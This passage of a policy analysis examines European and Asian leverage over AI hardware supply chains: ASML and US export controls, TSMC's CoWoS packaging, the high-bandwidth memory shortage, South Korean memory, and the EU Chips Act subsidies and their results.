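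The history of the controls supports Casteels on the main point. In October 2023 Washington extended its rules to machines that Dutch controls did not cover, and the Netherlands followed within a year. The MATCH Act would make this sequence a formal procedure, with a 150-day deadline for consent and American controls if consent is not given. These terms suggest that Washington would prefer Dutch cooperation but does not think it needs it.

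Bruegel's argument is stronger if one considers how Washington could respond if the Dutch government and ASML both refused to comply. The obvious penalty would be to cut ASML off from American parts, including the light sources, but that would stop production of EUV machines and delay the factories that TSMC, Intel and Samsung are building in the United States. Both sides would suffer badly, so the American threat is not entirely credible either.

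ASML, however, would have little reason to let things go that far. Complying with American rules on China puts at most about a fifth of its expected 2026 revenue at risk, while losing American parts would threaten most of its business. A target in the model by Clayton and colleagues faces this same choice. ASML would therefore probably comply even if Dutch ministers told it not to.

Dutch consent is still useful to the United States. ASML engineers maintain the company's machines in China, Dutch customs officers check what leaves the country, and Dutch officials know the company well. CSIS reports that BIS has lost many experienced staff and reduced its contacts with foreign governments, which makes it harder for the United States to enforce detailed rules abroad alone. The Netherlands can offer to help with enforcement and hope for more time, softer wording or exemptions in return. This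 influence is modest and comes from offering cooperation rather than threatening to withhold it.

The low European share of ASML's sales also means that a ban on EUV exports, unlike one on power-chip exports, would hardly affect European factories other than Intel's Irish plant. Casteels does not discuss this. ASML and its suppliers would bear the first costs, and European buyers of phones and servers would feel the effect later, as chips became scarce.

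The Netherlands probably has more leverage over China than over the United States. Chinese factories need ASML's DUV machines and engineers, and have few substitutes for them. During the Nexperia dispute, The Hague could in principle have threatened to halt servicing of the machines, though there is no sign that it did. Each new American rule reduces Dutch leverage, because the Netherlands cannot threaten to withhold machines that China is already unable to buy. The MATCH Act would remove most of the leverage that remains. It would also expose the Netherlands to more Chinese retaliation, which CSIS considers a serious risk because Dutch manufacturers rely on Chinese materials.

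### Pooling export control in the EU

One answer to Casteels' objection is to make export control a European power. The EU already has a common list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, but national governments decide on licences. The Dutch DUV rules of 2023 and 2024 were national measures, so CSIS goes too far when it writes that the Netherlands and Japan cannot on their own control goods that are not listed by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries on sensitive exports.

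Poitiers and Schenk argue that EU-level control would spread the cost of countermeasures across the EU and make it harder for a foreign power to pressure a single member state. But they add that export decisions depend on intelligence, which national services hold, and on close knowledge of the companies, which Brussels often lacks. They therefore suggest a hybrid based on the EU's rules for screening foreign investment. National governments would share information and consult one another but keep the final decision, and the Commission could give its opinion on cases that affect several countries.

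The hybrid would be easy to introduce but would change little in a dispute over ASML. Under the investment rules, a government has to consider the Commission's opinion but can decide against it. The Netherlands could still accept American terms alone, and other member states could not stop it. The hybrid would not limit the reach of American law either, because the foreign direct product rule does not depend on which European authority issues the licence. The hybrid's main benefit would be that the German government would learn about a planned concession before the Dutch made it, which matters to Zeiss and Trumpf.

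Full pooling would do more, because a threat from the EU as a whole would be more believable than one from the Netherlands. The EU's economy is many times larger, and it can retaliate in other areas of trade. The EU has had a version of this power since December 2023, when its Anti-Coercion Instrument took effect. Once a qualified majority of member states has found that another country is coercing the EU or a member state, the Commission can restrict trade with that country, including exports. In principle, the EU could use this power if Washington imposed the MATCH Act on the Netherlands.

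Governments would have trouble agreeing to do so. Most of the losses from a dispute over ASML would fall on the Netherlands and Germany, while Ireland and others would worry about American investment. The United States could also respond in areas where Europe depends on it, such as defence, intelligence and access to AI models. CSIS mentions concern that Washington might withhold weapons and intelligence from countries that do not adopt its export controls. Pooling would therefore help with the harm from retaliation, which Dylan's second and third conditions concern, but it would add the condition that enough governments agree to take the risk.

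### What Europe could demand of AI developers

Suppose European governments overcame all this and threatened to stop EUV exports unless AI developers accepted certain conditions. ASML makes around 70 EUV machines a year. If the world's factories already have about 350, which is the right order of magnitude, a one-year halt would leave them with a sixth less EUV capacity than planned (70 out of 420). After two years the gap would be over a quarter. Since a new machine takes months to install and approve, the shortfall in chips would begin months after the first missed deliveries.

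The effect on AI companies would be even smaller at first, because they can usually outbid the phone and computer makers that also use leading-edge capacity. A one-year halt might slow the growth of AI compute only slightly. A longer halt would be serious because no other company could fill the gap, but governments would have to keep it up for years against American pressure.

Stopping maintenance would work faster. ASML's engineers work inside its customers' factories, and EUV machines need constant attention. If the engineers left and spare parts ran out, output would begin to fall at every leading-edge factory within weeks or months. This is Europe's most powerful threat but also its least believable, because carrying it out would damage the world economy, including Europe's, and give the United States a strong reason to take over ASML's American operations. ASML's total revenue in 2025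 equalled roughly 3 per cent of the Dutch economy, though part of it pays foreign suppliers.

TSMC, Nvidia and usually a cloud company also stand between ASML and an AI developer. To impose safety tests on a developer, European governments would have to make TSMC refuse chips to Nvidia until Nvidia stopped supplying that developer. The American foundry rule shows that a government can impose conditions one or two steps along a supply chain, but the United States has the advantage that most of TSMC's customers are there. European conditions on American AI companies would meet opposition at each step.

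The EU can set conditions more directly through its AI Act, which requires developers that offer the most capable models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers that fail to comply can be fined or lose access to the European market. These penalties fall on the companies whose behaviour the EU wants to change, and they do not put ASML at risk.

Monitoring is a more promising use of ASML's position. In July 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML's executives that Washington believed an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML denied it and said it could account for every installed machine through the telemetry each one sends back. The company therefore knows where the world's capacity to print leading-edge chips is, and roughly how fast it is growing. The Dutch government could ask for this information, perhaps as a condition of export licences, and share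 it with other governments that want to forecast AI compute. The data would not show who buys the chips, because a lithography machine prints whatever pattern its owner loads. That would require TSMC's customer records, some of which already go to Washington.

The most realistic Dutch demand might be guaranteed access to AI, which European users of Anthropic's best models lacked in June 2026. Washington wants the Netherlands to cooperate willingly on exports to China, so the Dutch could offer to match American controls in return for assured access to frontier models and accelerators, without making any threat. The offer would be less attractive to Washington if Congress passed the MATCH Act, because the United States could then get the controls without giving anything in return.

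The Dutch government has so far used its cooperation for purposes other than gaining access to AI models. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains. Darroch writes that the government hoped joining would convince Congress that ASML needed no further restrictions. If it also asked for access to AI models, it might have to accept tighter limits on ASML's sales to China, the sales that Sjoerdsma was going to Washington to protect.

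## Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory

An EUV machine helps print the processor inside an AI accelerator, but the processor is of little use until it is packaged with fast memory. TSMC does most of that packaging in Taiwan, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make essentially all of the memory. Both packaging and memory ran short in 2026. Packaging also matters to the mature-node question because it uses a large piece of silicon made on an old process.

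### How an accelerator is put together

A processor running a large model reads from memory constantly, at a speed that depends on the number of connections between the two and how fast each one switches. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, has 2,048 data connections. In Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, each connection runs at 8 to 11.7 gigabits a second, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026). At 11 gigabits, one stack delivers 2,048 × 11 / 8 = 2,816 gigabytes a second. An ordinary circuit board has no room for so many wires, so the memory has to sit beside the processor on an interposer, which has much denser wiring.

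TSMC calls its method CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". It has roughly five steps.

1. A factory makes the interposer as a wafer with fine wiring on top and copper channels, called through-silicon vias, running down through it.
2. Machines place the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on the wafer, each on thousands of tiny solder bumps.
3. An oven melts the solder to make the joints, and resin fills the gaps between them.
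4. The factory thins the wafer from below until the copper channels show, then cuts it into modules.
5. Each module goes onto a substrate, a small board that spreads its connections out far enough for a server board to use.

Heat is the main difficulty, because the parts expand at different rates and tens of thousands of bumps must survive three rounds of melting without a short circuit. 黃 (2026), in *台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積*, reports that 98 to 99 per cent of TSMC's modules still work. Each of these modules covers about 4,700 square millimetres, 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Rectangles this large fit badly on a round wafer, so a 300 mm wafer yields only six or seven modules, using about 45 per cent of its area.

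### An old process in a new bottleneck

An interposer of this kind is mostly wiring, with wires far thicker than those in a processor, so an old factory can make it. Xilinx's Virtex-7 2000T, an early example made by TSMC in 2011, had 28 nm dies on a 65 nm interposer. The industry still generally describes silicon interposers as 65 nm-class. Nvidia's Blackwell uses small mature-node bridges instead of a full silicon interposer. AI accelerators therefore depend on mature-node silicon, as the term is usually defined, for their most important connections.

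This dependence gives little leverage to a region that merely has 65 nm factories. The European Commission describes the EU's production at 40 to 90 nm as robust, and one of those plants could probably learn to make interposers, but so could many plants elsewhere. UMC of Taiwan is already taking some of TSMC's overflow, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

TSMC's packaging line is scarce, including the engineers, thermal models and special materials that keep its yield high. TSMC also makes the processor dies and can take responsibility for the whole module. If a joint fails, the customer may lose the processor and all of its memory stacks, so an accelerator company has good reason to avoid an unproven packager. 黃 estimates that moving a product to Intel or Samsung takes at least two to three years, including testing and the start of mass production. Intel mostly uses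 its Foveros packaging for its own chips, and Samsung has less experience of volume production.

Estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2026 differ. 黃 gives 120,000 wafers a month, too few to meet even Nvidia's demand, and AsiaAI.FYI gives 130,000. TrendForce counts 150,000 for "CoWoS-class" packaging (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*), which may include similar lines at other companies. TSMC's chief executive called capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). It was still short in September, when Nvidia and Apple held most of TSMC's advanced production and packaging capacity (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). TSMC has reportedly considered raising its packaging prices by 20 per cent (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20%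 CoWoS price increase*).

Packaging lines take less time to expand than wafer factories. Equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, and TSMC should reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). TrendForce expects 275,000 wafers a month across all CoWoS-class packaging by the end of that year. TSMC also plans to replace round wafers with square panels, starting with a first version in 2028, and 黃 expects this to raise the usable area to over 80 per cent. The shortage may therefore ease in a few years, but TSMC could keep its share, about 90 per cent by Akimitsu's count, for much longer because it is doing most of the expanding.

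### Packaging outside Taiwan

The value of American wafer factories depends on where these packaging lines are. TSMC can make Blackwell dies in Arizona, but it had no CoWoS line nearby when the first wafer came out. In September 2026, AsiaAI.FYI still considered it an open question how much of Arizona's output could stay in the United States for packaging. Any die sent to Taiwan for packaging has to pass through Taiwanese customs twice before Nvidia can sell it. Taiwan's government could then block chips from an American factory, much as China blocked Nexperia chips whose wafers were made in Hamburg.

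American packaging projects will weaken this hold. TSMC plans packaging plants in Arizona, and Amkor, an American contract packager, is building a $7 billion site near Phoenix, where it expects to start production in 2028. Intel packages chips in New Mexico with a rival method, EMIB, which puts small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of using a full interposer. Wang reports that outside packagers are also expanding to help with TSMC's overflow. Europe has no comparable line, though Silicon Box of Singapore has won a subsidy for a packaging plant in Novara, Italy.

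Taiwan's leverage over chips made in Arizona would last only until the United States had its own packaging, and threatening to use it would speed up the American packaging projects. A threat would also damage customers' trust in TSMC, a concern that has already made Taiwan's government cautious in its dispute with South Africa.

### Hybrid bonding and Besi

Some European policy analysts see packaging tools as a better route to influence than packaging plants. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, names advanced packaging and photonics as two of Europe's most promising bets in its *Submission to the European Commission’s public consultation for the Chips Act*. It argues that Europe could cheaply gain influence over AI hardware through hybrid bonding, where the Dutch toolmaker Besi and the Belgian research institute imec are strong.

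Hybrid bonding joins chips without solder. Each chip has copper pads set slightly below the surface of a glass-like insulator. A machine presses two of these surfaces together, the insulator sticks, and heating makes the copper expand until the pads fuse. Solder bumps in current packages are typically about 40 micrometres apart, while hybrid bonds can be 9 micrometres apart or closer. Connections per unit area rise with the inverse square of the spacing, so 9-micrometre spacing allows about (40/9)² ≈ 20 times as many. The surfaces must be almost perfectly flat and clean, because a single speck of dust can ruin a bond.

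Besi leads in machines that place individual dies for hybrid bonding. ASMPT, based in Singapore, competes with it directly, and South Korean toolmakers, including Samsung's subsidiary Semes, are developing their own machines. EV Group of Austria and SUSS MicroTec of Germany make equipment that bonds whole wafers. Besi works closely with the American company Applied Materials, whose equipment prepares the surfaces for bonding and which bought 9 per cent of Besi in 2025.

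AMD already uses hybrid bonding in its AI accelerators, while Nvidia's Blackwell and current HBM use solder. The industry body that sets memory standards allowed taller HBM4 stacks, which let memory makers delay switching to hybrid bonding. If later generations need it, Besi's machines could become necessary in both processor packaging and memory factories, and cutting off their supply would slow the expansion of both.

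Besi would still be a much weaker chokepoint than ASML. Its 2024 revenue was about €600 million, an amount a large chipmaker could spend on developing an alternative. Factories could keep using the machines they already had, and Besi does much of its manufacturing in Malaysia, which limits what Dutch customs could stop. The Centre for Future Generations reasonably presents hybrid bonding as an opportunity for future leverage.

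### How HBM is made

To build an HBM stack, manufacturers etch through-silicon vias into DRAM wafers, thin the dies to less than a tenth of a millimetre and stack eight or more of them on a base die that manages data traffic. Taller stacks are more likely to fail. If each layer joined correctly 99 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of eight-layer stacks would work (0.99⁸) but only 89 per cent of twelve-layer stacks (0.99¹²). HBM4 is harder to build than its predecessor because it has more connections and larger dies. Some makers also use a logic process for the base die, according to TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity* (2025). South Korea's SK Hynix gets that die from TSMC, so its HBM4 depends on a Taiwanese factory.

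Only three firms sell HBM in quantity because few firms make DRAM. Price collapses drove most other manufacturers out of the market, including Germany's Qimonda, Europe's last large DRAM maker, which went bankrupt in 2009. The EU now has no significant memory production. A newcomer would have to master both DRAM production and stacking, then pass each accelerator company's tests. China's CXMT is growing quickly in ordinary DRAM and is the most likely fourth supplier.

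HBM also takes a lot of wafer space. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates HBM's share of the three makers' DRAM wafers and its share of the bits they supply. Comparing the two shares shows how many wafers HBM needs per bit relative to ordinary DRAM.

| End of | HBM share of wafers | HBM share of bits | Wafers per bit, relative to ordinary DRAM |
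|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

Sean reports that TrendForce's own figure for the last column is three to four. By either measure, each extra gigabit of HBM reduces the world's supply of memory for phones, computers and ordinary servers by several gigabits.

### How the shortage changed the bargaining

In May 2025, when Nvidia began negotiating HBM supplies for 2026, buyers had more bargaining power and got prices well below those of 2025. Bargaining power shifted toward suppliers in the third quarter, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding* (2025). Cloud companies needed far more servers than they had expected and bought up DDR5, the standard server memory. HBM had cost four to five times as much as server DDR5, and TrendForce expected that ratio to fall to one to two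 times by the end of 2026.

The wafer ratio explains why this helped the memory makers. If HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, it must sell for about three times the price per bit to earn the same revenue per wafer. Below that ratio, makers do better with ordinary DRAM, even before counting the cost of stacking. In the first quarter of 2026, a standard DDR5 server module overtook HBM in revenue per wafer. The makers could then credibly threaten to move wafers away from HBM, and they renegotiated contracts they had priced too low.

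Ordinary DRAM contract prices roughly tripled in the first half of 2026, based on the quarterly increases James reports. Forecasts for HBM prices rose later. In January, S&P Global (2026) cited analysts who expected much smaller price rises for HBM than for ordinary DRAM. By November, TrendForce was predicting that the average HBM price would rise 122 per cent in 2027, from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit, with HBM4 at $3 to $5.50.

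Actual contracts seem to fall within that range. *“HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (박, 2026) reports that the investment bank Cantor heard at a trade fair in August that SK Hynix would charge Nvidia $32 per gigabyte for HBM4, Broadcom $36 and AMD $40, or $4 to $5 per gigabit. Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra was to carry 384 gigabytes, which would cost about $12,300 at Nvidia's price and $5,100 at the 2026 average.

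HBM supply falls far short of demand, though estimates of the gap vary. A February forecast from the consultancy IBS, which the European Commission reproduces, puts supply at 56 to 66 per cent of demand. Sinolink Securities puts the capacity gap at 50 to 60 per cent, according to 金融界's *集邦咨询预计2027年存储器供应持续吃紧，同年HBM混合平均售价同比增幅可达121%* (2026). That means makers meet 63 to 67 per cent of demand, close to the IBS figure, if the gap is a share of supply, but only 40 to 50 per cent if it is a share of demand. SK Hynix told investors in October that demand was twice supply and that its DRAM and HBM capacity was sold out until 2029, according to a headline on the Chinese financial site that published 华尔街见闻's *高盛存储专家会* (2026). The site also reports TrendForce's view that a lack of cleanroom space and slow equipment deliveries will prevent any real increase in DRAM capacity before 2028.

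TrendForce expects the pressure on ordinary DRAM prices to ease only slowly. It forecasts that prices will rise in the first half of 2027 and then by 0 to 5 per cent in each of the last two quarters, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Together, the quarterly forecasts imply that prices at the end of 2027 will be 8 to 31 per cent higher than a year earlier.

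The shortage has changed what AI companies build. TrendForce reports that Nvidia had planned twelve-layer HBM4E for Rubin Ultra, but in the third quarter of 2026 began to consider eight layers or the older HBM4. An eight-layer stack uses a third fewer DRAM dies, so the same supply makes 50 per cent more stacks. Each accelerator would have less memory, however, and *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) puts the price per gigabyte 10 to 20 per cent higher, because each stack still needs its own base die. Nvidia also halved the amount of another type of memory in its Vera Rubin modules.

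Unlike power-chip makers, memory makers can also raise the cost of AI significantly. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory takes 47 per cent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will take 68 per cent in 2027. If the 2026 figure is right, a 10 per cent rise in memory prices adds nearly 5 per cent to the cost of their capital projects. A similar rise in power-chip prices would add less than 0.1 per cent to the price of a rack.

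The buyers have some power too. Sean reports that Nvidia will account for 42 per cent of HBM demand in 2027 and Google for 31 per cent, so losing either would hurt any memory maker. Nvidia's lower price at SK Hynix probably reflects this. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to the end of October, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts. The memory makers got money and long contracts in return for their scarce wafers. There is no sign that any of them asked an AI company to change how it develops or releases its models.

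### Washington's hold on Korean memory

According to the Commission, South Korea had 41.9 per cent of the world's memory capacity in 2023, while the United States had 2.7 per cent. The two South Korean makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have about 79 per cent of that market. The substitution formula implies that losing their supply would multiply the price of HBM by 1.5 if it were easy to replace and by 23 if it were not. The higher figure is more realistic because there will be no spare capacity until 2028. Micron could not make nearly enough HBM to replace the lost supply, so most new accelerators would go without memory.

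South Korea's government would struggle to use this position, because the United States already decides where much of the memory may go. In December 2024 BIS used the foreign direct product rule to require licences for HBM exports to China, including those from South Korean factories. The requirement covers HBM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of package, which every generation in production exceeded. Officials treat HBM already mounted beside a processor as part of the accelerator, so a licence for Nvidia to sell H200s to China also covers the memory inside them.

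Beijing seems to look to Washington to lift the controls. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that China wanted the HBM rules eased as part of a trade deal. South Korean firms would gain from such a change, but China was seeking it from the US government, not South Korea's.

Samsung and SK Hynix are also exposed through their factories in China. Samsung makes NAND flash in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. These plants need American equipment and spare parts. BIS gave both companies standing permission to import them in 2023, then announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw the permission at the end of the year. BIS reportedly replaced it with approval for 2026 only, which leaves the companies dependent on a yearly decision in Washington. China has the same jurisdiction over these plants that it used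 against Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, though a ban on their output would also hurt Chinese electronics makers.

### What Seoul has gained

South Korean law requires licences for exports of strategic goods and treats advanced memory processes as national core technology, which lets officials block their transfer abroad. But chips made up about a fifth of the country's exports in 2024, so banning HBM sales to American companies would immediately hurt its own economy. Samsung has also promised about 70 per cent of its HBM capacity up to 2031 to customers with long-term contracts, according to Sinolink. The United States could retaliate by withholding chipmaking equipment, and it also helps defend South Korea against the North. Of the five premises, need and replacement hold more clearly for South Korean memory than for any European chip, but the country could not withstand the retaliation.

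Seoul has mostly left such decisions to the companies. In 2023, when China was preparing to restrict purchases from Micron, Washington reportedly asked South Korea to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from filling the gap. After the ban, South Korean officials said the companies would decide for themselves. This avoided offending either power, but South Korea gave up a chance to ask for something in return.

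South Korea won one concession on chips in its 2025 trade agreement with the United States. The United States promised that any future chip tariffs would be no worse than those offered to an economy with a comparable chip trade, which in practice means Taiwan. South Korea's memory industry may have helped it get this clause, since a tariff on HBM would raise costs for American AI companies. South Korea also promised $350 billion of investment, and the size of that promise suggests that it helped secure the clause too.

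South Korea has done better at securing access to compute. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that the country would receive more than 260,000 GPUs, including over 50,000 for government-backed projects and the rest for companies such as Samsung, SK and Hyundai. Nvidia needs SK Hynix and Samsung more than it needs most suppliers, which may have helped these buyers get priority. But they were also paying customers with large projects, so Nvidia might have made the deal anyway.

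A supplier can win a place in that queue without threatening anyone. South Korea's government could encourage its memory makers to write accelerator deliveries into their next long-term contracts, in exchange for a guaranteed share of their HBM. Nvidia could agree to this more easily than to a condition on how its customers develop AI, and neither side would have to break an existing contract. The deal would still need US approval for any accelerators covered by US export rules.

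## European chip subsidies and what they have bought

EU governments are trying to improve Europe's place in the AI supply chain with public money, and since 2022 they have won approval to give chip plants almost €14 billion. Most of the money supports mature or specialised processes. Intel cancelled the only planned factory that could have made AI processors.

### How the 2023 Chips Act works

The European Chips Act was a response to the chip shortage that followed the Covid-19 pandemic. The Commission proposed it in February 2022, and it took effect in September 2023. Its best-known goal, which the EU had already set in 2021, is to make 20 per cent of the world's cutting-edge semiconductors, measured by value, by 2030.

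Lotito (2026), in *The European Chips Act*, a review for the European Parliament's research service, describes the act's three pillars.

1. The Chips for Europe initiative pays for research infrastructure. This includes pilot lines, which are small factories for trying out new processes, and a shared online platform for chip designers. It also includes a fund for start-ups.
2. The second pillar lets governments subsidise plants that are "first of a kind" in Europe.
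3. The third sets up monitoring and crisis powers, and a European Semiconductor Board on which the member states sit.

The second pillar has attracted by far the most money. EU treaties generally forbid governments to subsidise companies in ways that distort competition, so the Commission must approve each exception. For a first-of-a-kind plant, it checks whether the company would build without aid and limits the aid to the funding gap, the part of the cost that expected profits will not cover. If a plant costs €10 billion and its expected profits are worth €6 billion today after discounting for time and risk, the government may pay up to €4 billion.

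A factory can qualify as "first of a kind" with a process that TSMC has run in Taiwan for a decade, provided nobody has built or committed to build anything similar in the EU. The rule stops governments from bidding against one another for identical plants. It also rewards novelty, which is a poor guide to what Europe would miss in a crisis, since carmakers ran out of old types of chips during the Nexperia dispute.

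In return for aid, ESMC, the TSMC joint venture in Dresden, accepted the European Chips Act's duty to fill crisis orders first and agreed to share unexpectedly high profits with the German state. The Commission can issue such orders only after the member states, voting in the Council, have declared a semiconductor crisis.

### Who pays

The European Chips Act aimed to raise €43 billion of public money by 2030, but the Commission controls only €4.5 billion of that, nearly all of it for research, according to Bruegel. National governments pay for the factories. Bruegel counted €13.75 billion of approved state aid, using a Commission list from December 2025. The United States had awarded $33.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans under its own chips law by January 2025, so its grants alone were more than twice the state aid Bruegel counted.

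Governments also give aid through "important projects of common European interest", a separate scheme for cross-border research and first production runs. According to Lotito, the two chip projects of this kind involve €10 billion of aid for 98 organisations in 14 countries. Some companies draw on both schemes, so accounts of how much aid a single plant received often differ.

Sources differ on total investment. Lotito reports that the Commission had approved aid for 11 first-of-a-kind projects worth over €32 billion in public and private money. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the draft of a second Chips Act, puts investment in production facilities under the same pillar at over €52 billion. The larger figure probably includes projects that were still awaiting approval.

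About half of the approved aid comes from Germany, a quarter from Italy and a fifth from France. This follows from the act's design, because permission to subsidise is of little use to a country that lacks either a large budget or a chip company that wants to build there. The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, says in *Key facts and findings* (2025) that reaching the 20 per cent target depends largely on member states and private investors, whom the Commission does not direct.

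### The main plants

| Plant | Owner | What it makes | State aid | Status in late 2026 | AI hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMC, Dresden | TSMC 70%; Bosch, Infineon and NXP 10% each | Logic chips at 28/22 nm and 16/12 nm | €5 billion | Under construction | Little, if any |
| Infineon, Dresden | Infineon | Power and analogue chips | €920 million | Opened in July; more equipment to come in 2027 | Yes, power chips |
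| STMicroelectronics, Catania | STMicroelectronics | Silicon carbide power chips | €2 billion, plus €293 million for an earlier project | Start planned for 2026, full output for 2033 | Some, mostly in future racks |
| Silicon Box, Novara | Silicon Box (Singapore) | Advanced packaging | €1.3 billion | Planned, full output in 2033 | Possible |
| Intel, Magdeburg | Intel | Leading-edge logic chips | €9.9 billion promised | Cancelled in July 2025 | Would have been likely |

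ESMC received the most aid. Its plant will cost more than €10 billion and should process 40,000 wafers a month, each 300 mm across. The European Commission expects it to be fully operational in 2028. It is an open foundry, so any company may place orders, but TSMC planned it for European makers of car and industrial chips, including its three partners in the project. They need processes like the plant's for microcontrollers and for chips that run car displays and driving aids. The same processes suit the management controllers in servers, so a few of the plant's chips could end up in AI data centres, though none will be accelerators.

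Infineon's Dresden plant is the only one on the list with a large AI business today, yet it received about 7 per cent of the approved aid. The new capacity should ease the shortage of AI power chips, though Germany agreed to the subsidy before that shortage appeared.

STMicroelectronics is building a site at Catania, in Sicily, that will cover every step from growing silicon carbide crystals to assembling finished modules. Packaging on site would protect Catania's customers from a cut-off like the one at Nexperia. The plan relied mainly on demand from electric-car makers, who have bought less than the industry expected. AI racks that run at 800 volts could use some of the output, but Nvidia's move to that voltage begins only in 2027.

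At Novara, in northern Italy, Silicon Box plans to join small dies, called chiplets, into larger modules on square panels. Accelerators need roughly this kind of packaging, but accelerator companies avoid unproven packagers. Unless Silicon Box wins one as a customer, it would package other kinds of chips at Novara.

Intel's Magdeburg project would have been the flagship of Europe's chip subsidies. Intel announced it in 2022, and Germany promised €9.9 billion towards two factories expected to cost about €30 billion. Intel postponed the project in 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, before Germany had paid the subsidy. Bruegel notes that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, blamed a lack of customer commitments. Magdeburg would have made leading-edge processors, and Intel hoped to sell some of the capacity to other chip designers, so it was the one large project that might have brought accelerator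 production to the EU.

The promise to Intel equalled 72 per cent of all the aid the Commission has approved for other plants. In its account of the auditors' findings, EUbusiness notes that Europe's chip industry consists of a few large companies with expensive projects, so one failure can affect the whole sector. A subsidy also does not create customers, even when it covers about a third of the building costs, as Germany's would have.

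The rest of the approved aid went to less prominent projects:

- France backed a factory at Crolles with €2.9 billion. STMicroelectronics planned it with the American foundry GlobalFoundries, for chips at around 18 nm built on silicon-on-insulator wafers. These chips suit cars, phones and connected devices.
- Germany is giving GlobalFoundries €495 million to expand in Dresden and X-FAB, a specialist foundry, €128 million for a plant in Erfurt.
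- The Czech Republic is supporting onsemi's silicon carbide plant at Rožnov with €450 million. The American company also sells power chips for AI servers.
- Austria is giving €227 million to ams Osram, which makes sensors and light-emitting chips near Graz.

Together with the larger awards, these come to €13.7 billion, close to Bruegel's count. Slightly more than half goes to plants controlled by companies from outside the EU, chiefly TSMC. A European subsidy can bring such a company's factory to Dresden, but the process recipes usually stay with engineers in its home country.

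### Results so far

The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) found reasonable progress in carrying out the act but judged it "very unlikely to be sufficient" to reach the 20 per cent target. At the time of the audit, the Commission had approved four of a possible 13 first-of-a-kind plants, and six more were in negotiation. The crisis powers were not ready for use. Lotito adds that the auditors criticised the Commission for proposing the act without a full impact assessment or first finding out why a 2013 chip strategy had failed.

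The auditors quoted a Commission forecast from July 2024 that the EU's share of the world's chip value chain would rise from 9.8 per cent in 2022 to 11.7 per cent in 2030. The Commission has since published a forecast of almost no change, from 11.7 per cent in 2023 to 11.6 per cent in 2030. The value chain covers much more than chips, and Europe's position differs greatly from one part to another.

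| Segment | EU share of revenue, 2023 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | 27.9% | 33.5% |
| Design software | 20.6% | 17.9% |
| Materials | 16.8% | 18.7% |
| Chips | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| Foundries (part of chips) | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Whole value chain | 11.7% | 11.6% |

Equipment sales, mainly ASML's, keep the total from falling. The share of chip sales shrinks even though governments have subsidised chip plants but hardly any equipment makers. Part of the reason may be that the Commission counts only the revenue of companies with headquarters in the EU, which probably leaves out most of what ESMC will earn for TSMC. The larger reason is that the market is growing fastest in AI processors and memory, which European companies do not make.

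Factory capacity is a more direct test of the subsidies. The Commission expects it to grow 30 per cent, from 1.07 million wafers a month in 2023 to 1.39 million in 2030. Lotito, citing the Commission's evaluation of the act, puts the growth at 38 per cent. Either way, the EU's share of world capacity stays at about 8 per cent, because other regions are building just as fast.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a 20 per cent share would have cost. If 1.39 million wafers are 8.1 per cent of the world total, the rest of the world will have about 15.8 million. To hold a fifth of the total, the EU would need 3.9 million, which is 2.55 million more than it plans. Elsewhere in the same document, the Commission assumes that €40 billion of investment buys 222,000 wafers a month of mostly mature capacity. At that price, the missing capacity would cost about €460 billion, even if no other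 region responded by building more. The comparison is loose because the target refers to the value of chips, not the number of wafers, but it gives a rough idea of how far the funding fell short of the target.

Even the newer forecast may be too optimistic about sales. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) reports that the world chip market was worth $796 billion in 2025 and should reach $1.51 trillion in 2026, mostly because of AI. If European chipmakers had a tenth of the market in 2025 and their sales then grew by 7.7 per cent, the yearly rate the Commission expects, their share would fall below 6 per cent in 2026. They would be selling more chips, but in a market where memory prices had roughly tripled.

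The act has had some successes that market share does not capture. Lotito reports that annual chip investment in the EU was about five times its earlier level. The first pillar set up five pilot lines, although its design platform had no users by the end of the evaluation period in November 2025. Start-ups used up a €300 million allocation within two years, which shows that they wanted the money but not whether it helped them grow. Lotito also criticises the Commission for calling the short observation period a "rather marginal" limitation. Most of the subsidised plants had not started production at the time of the evaluation.

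### The Chips Act 2.0 proposal

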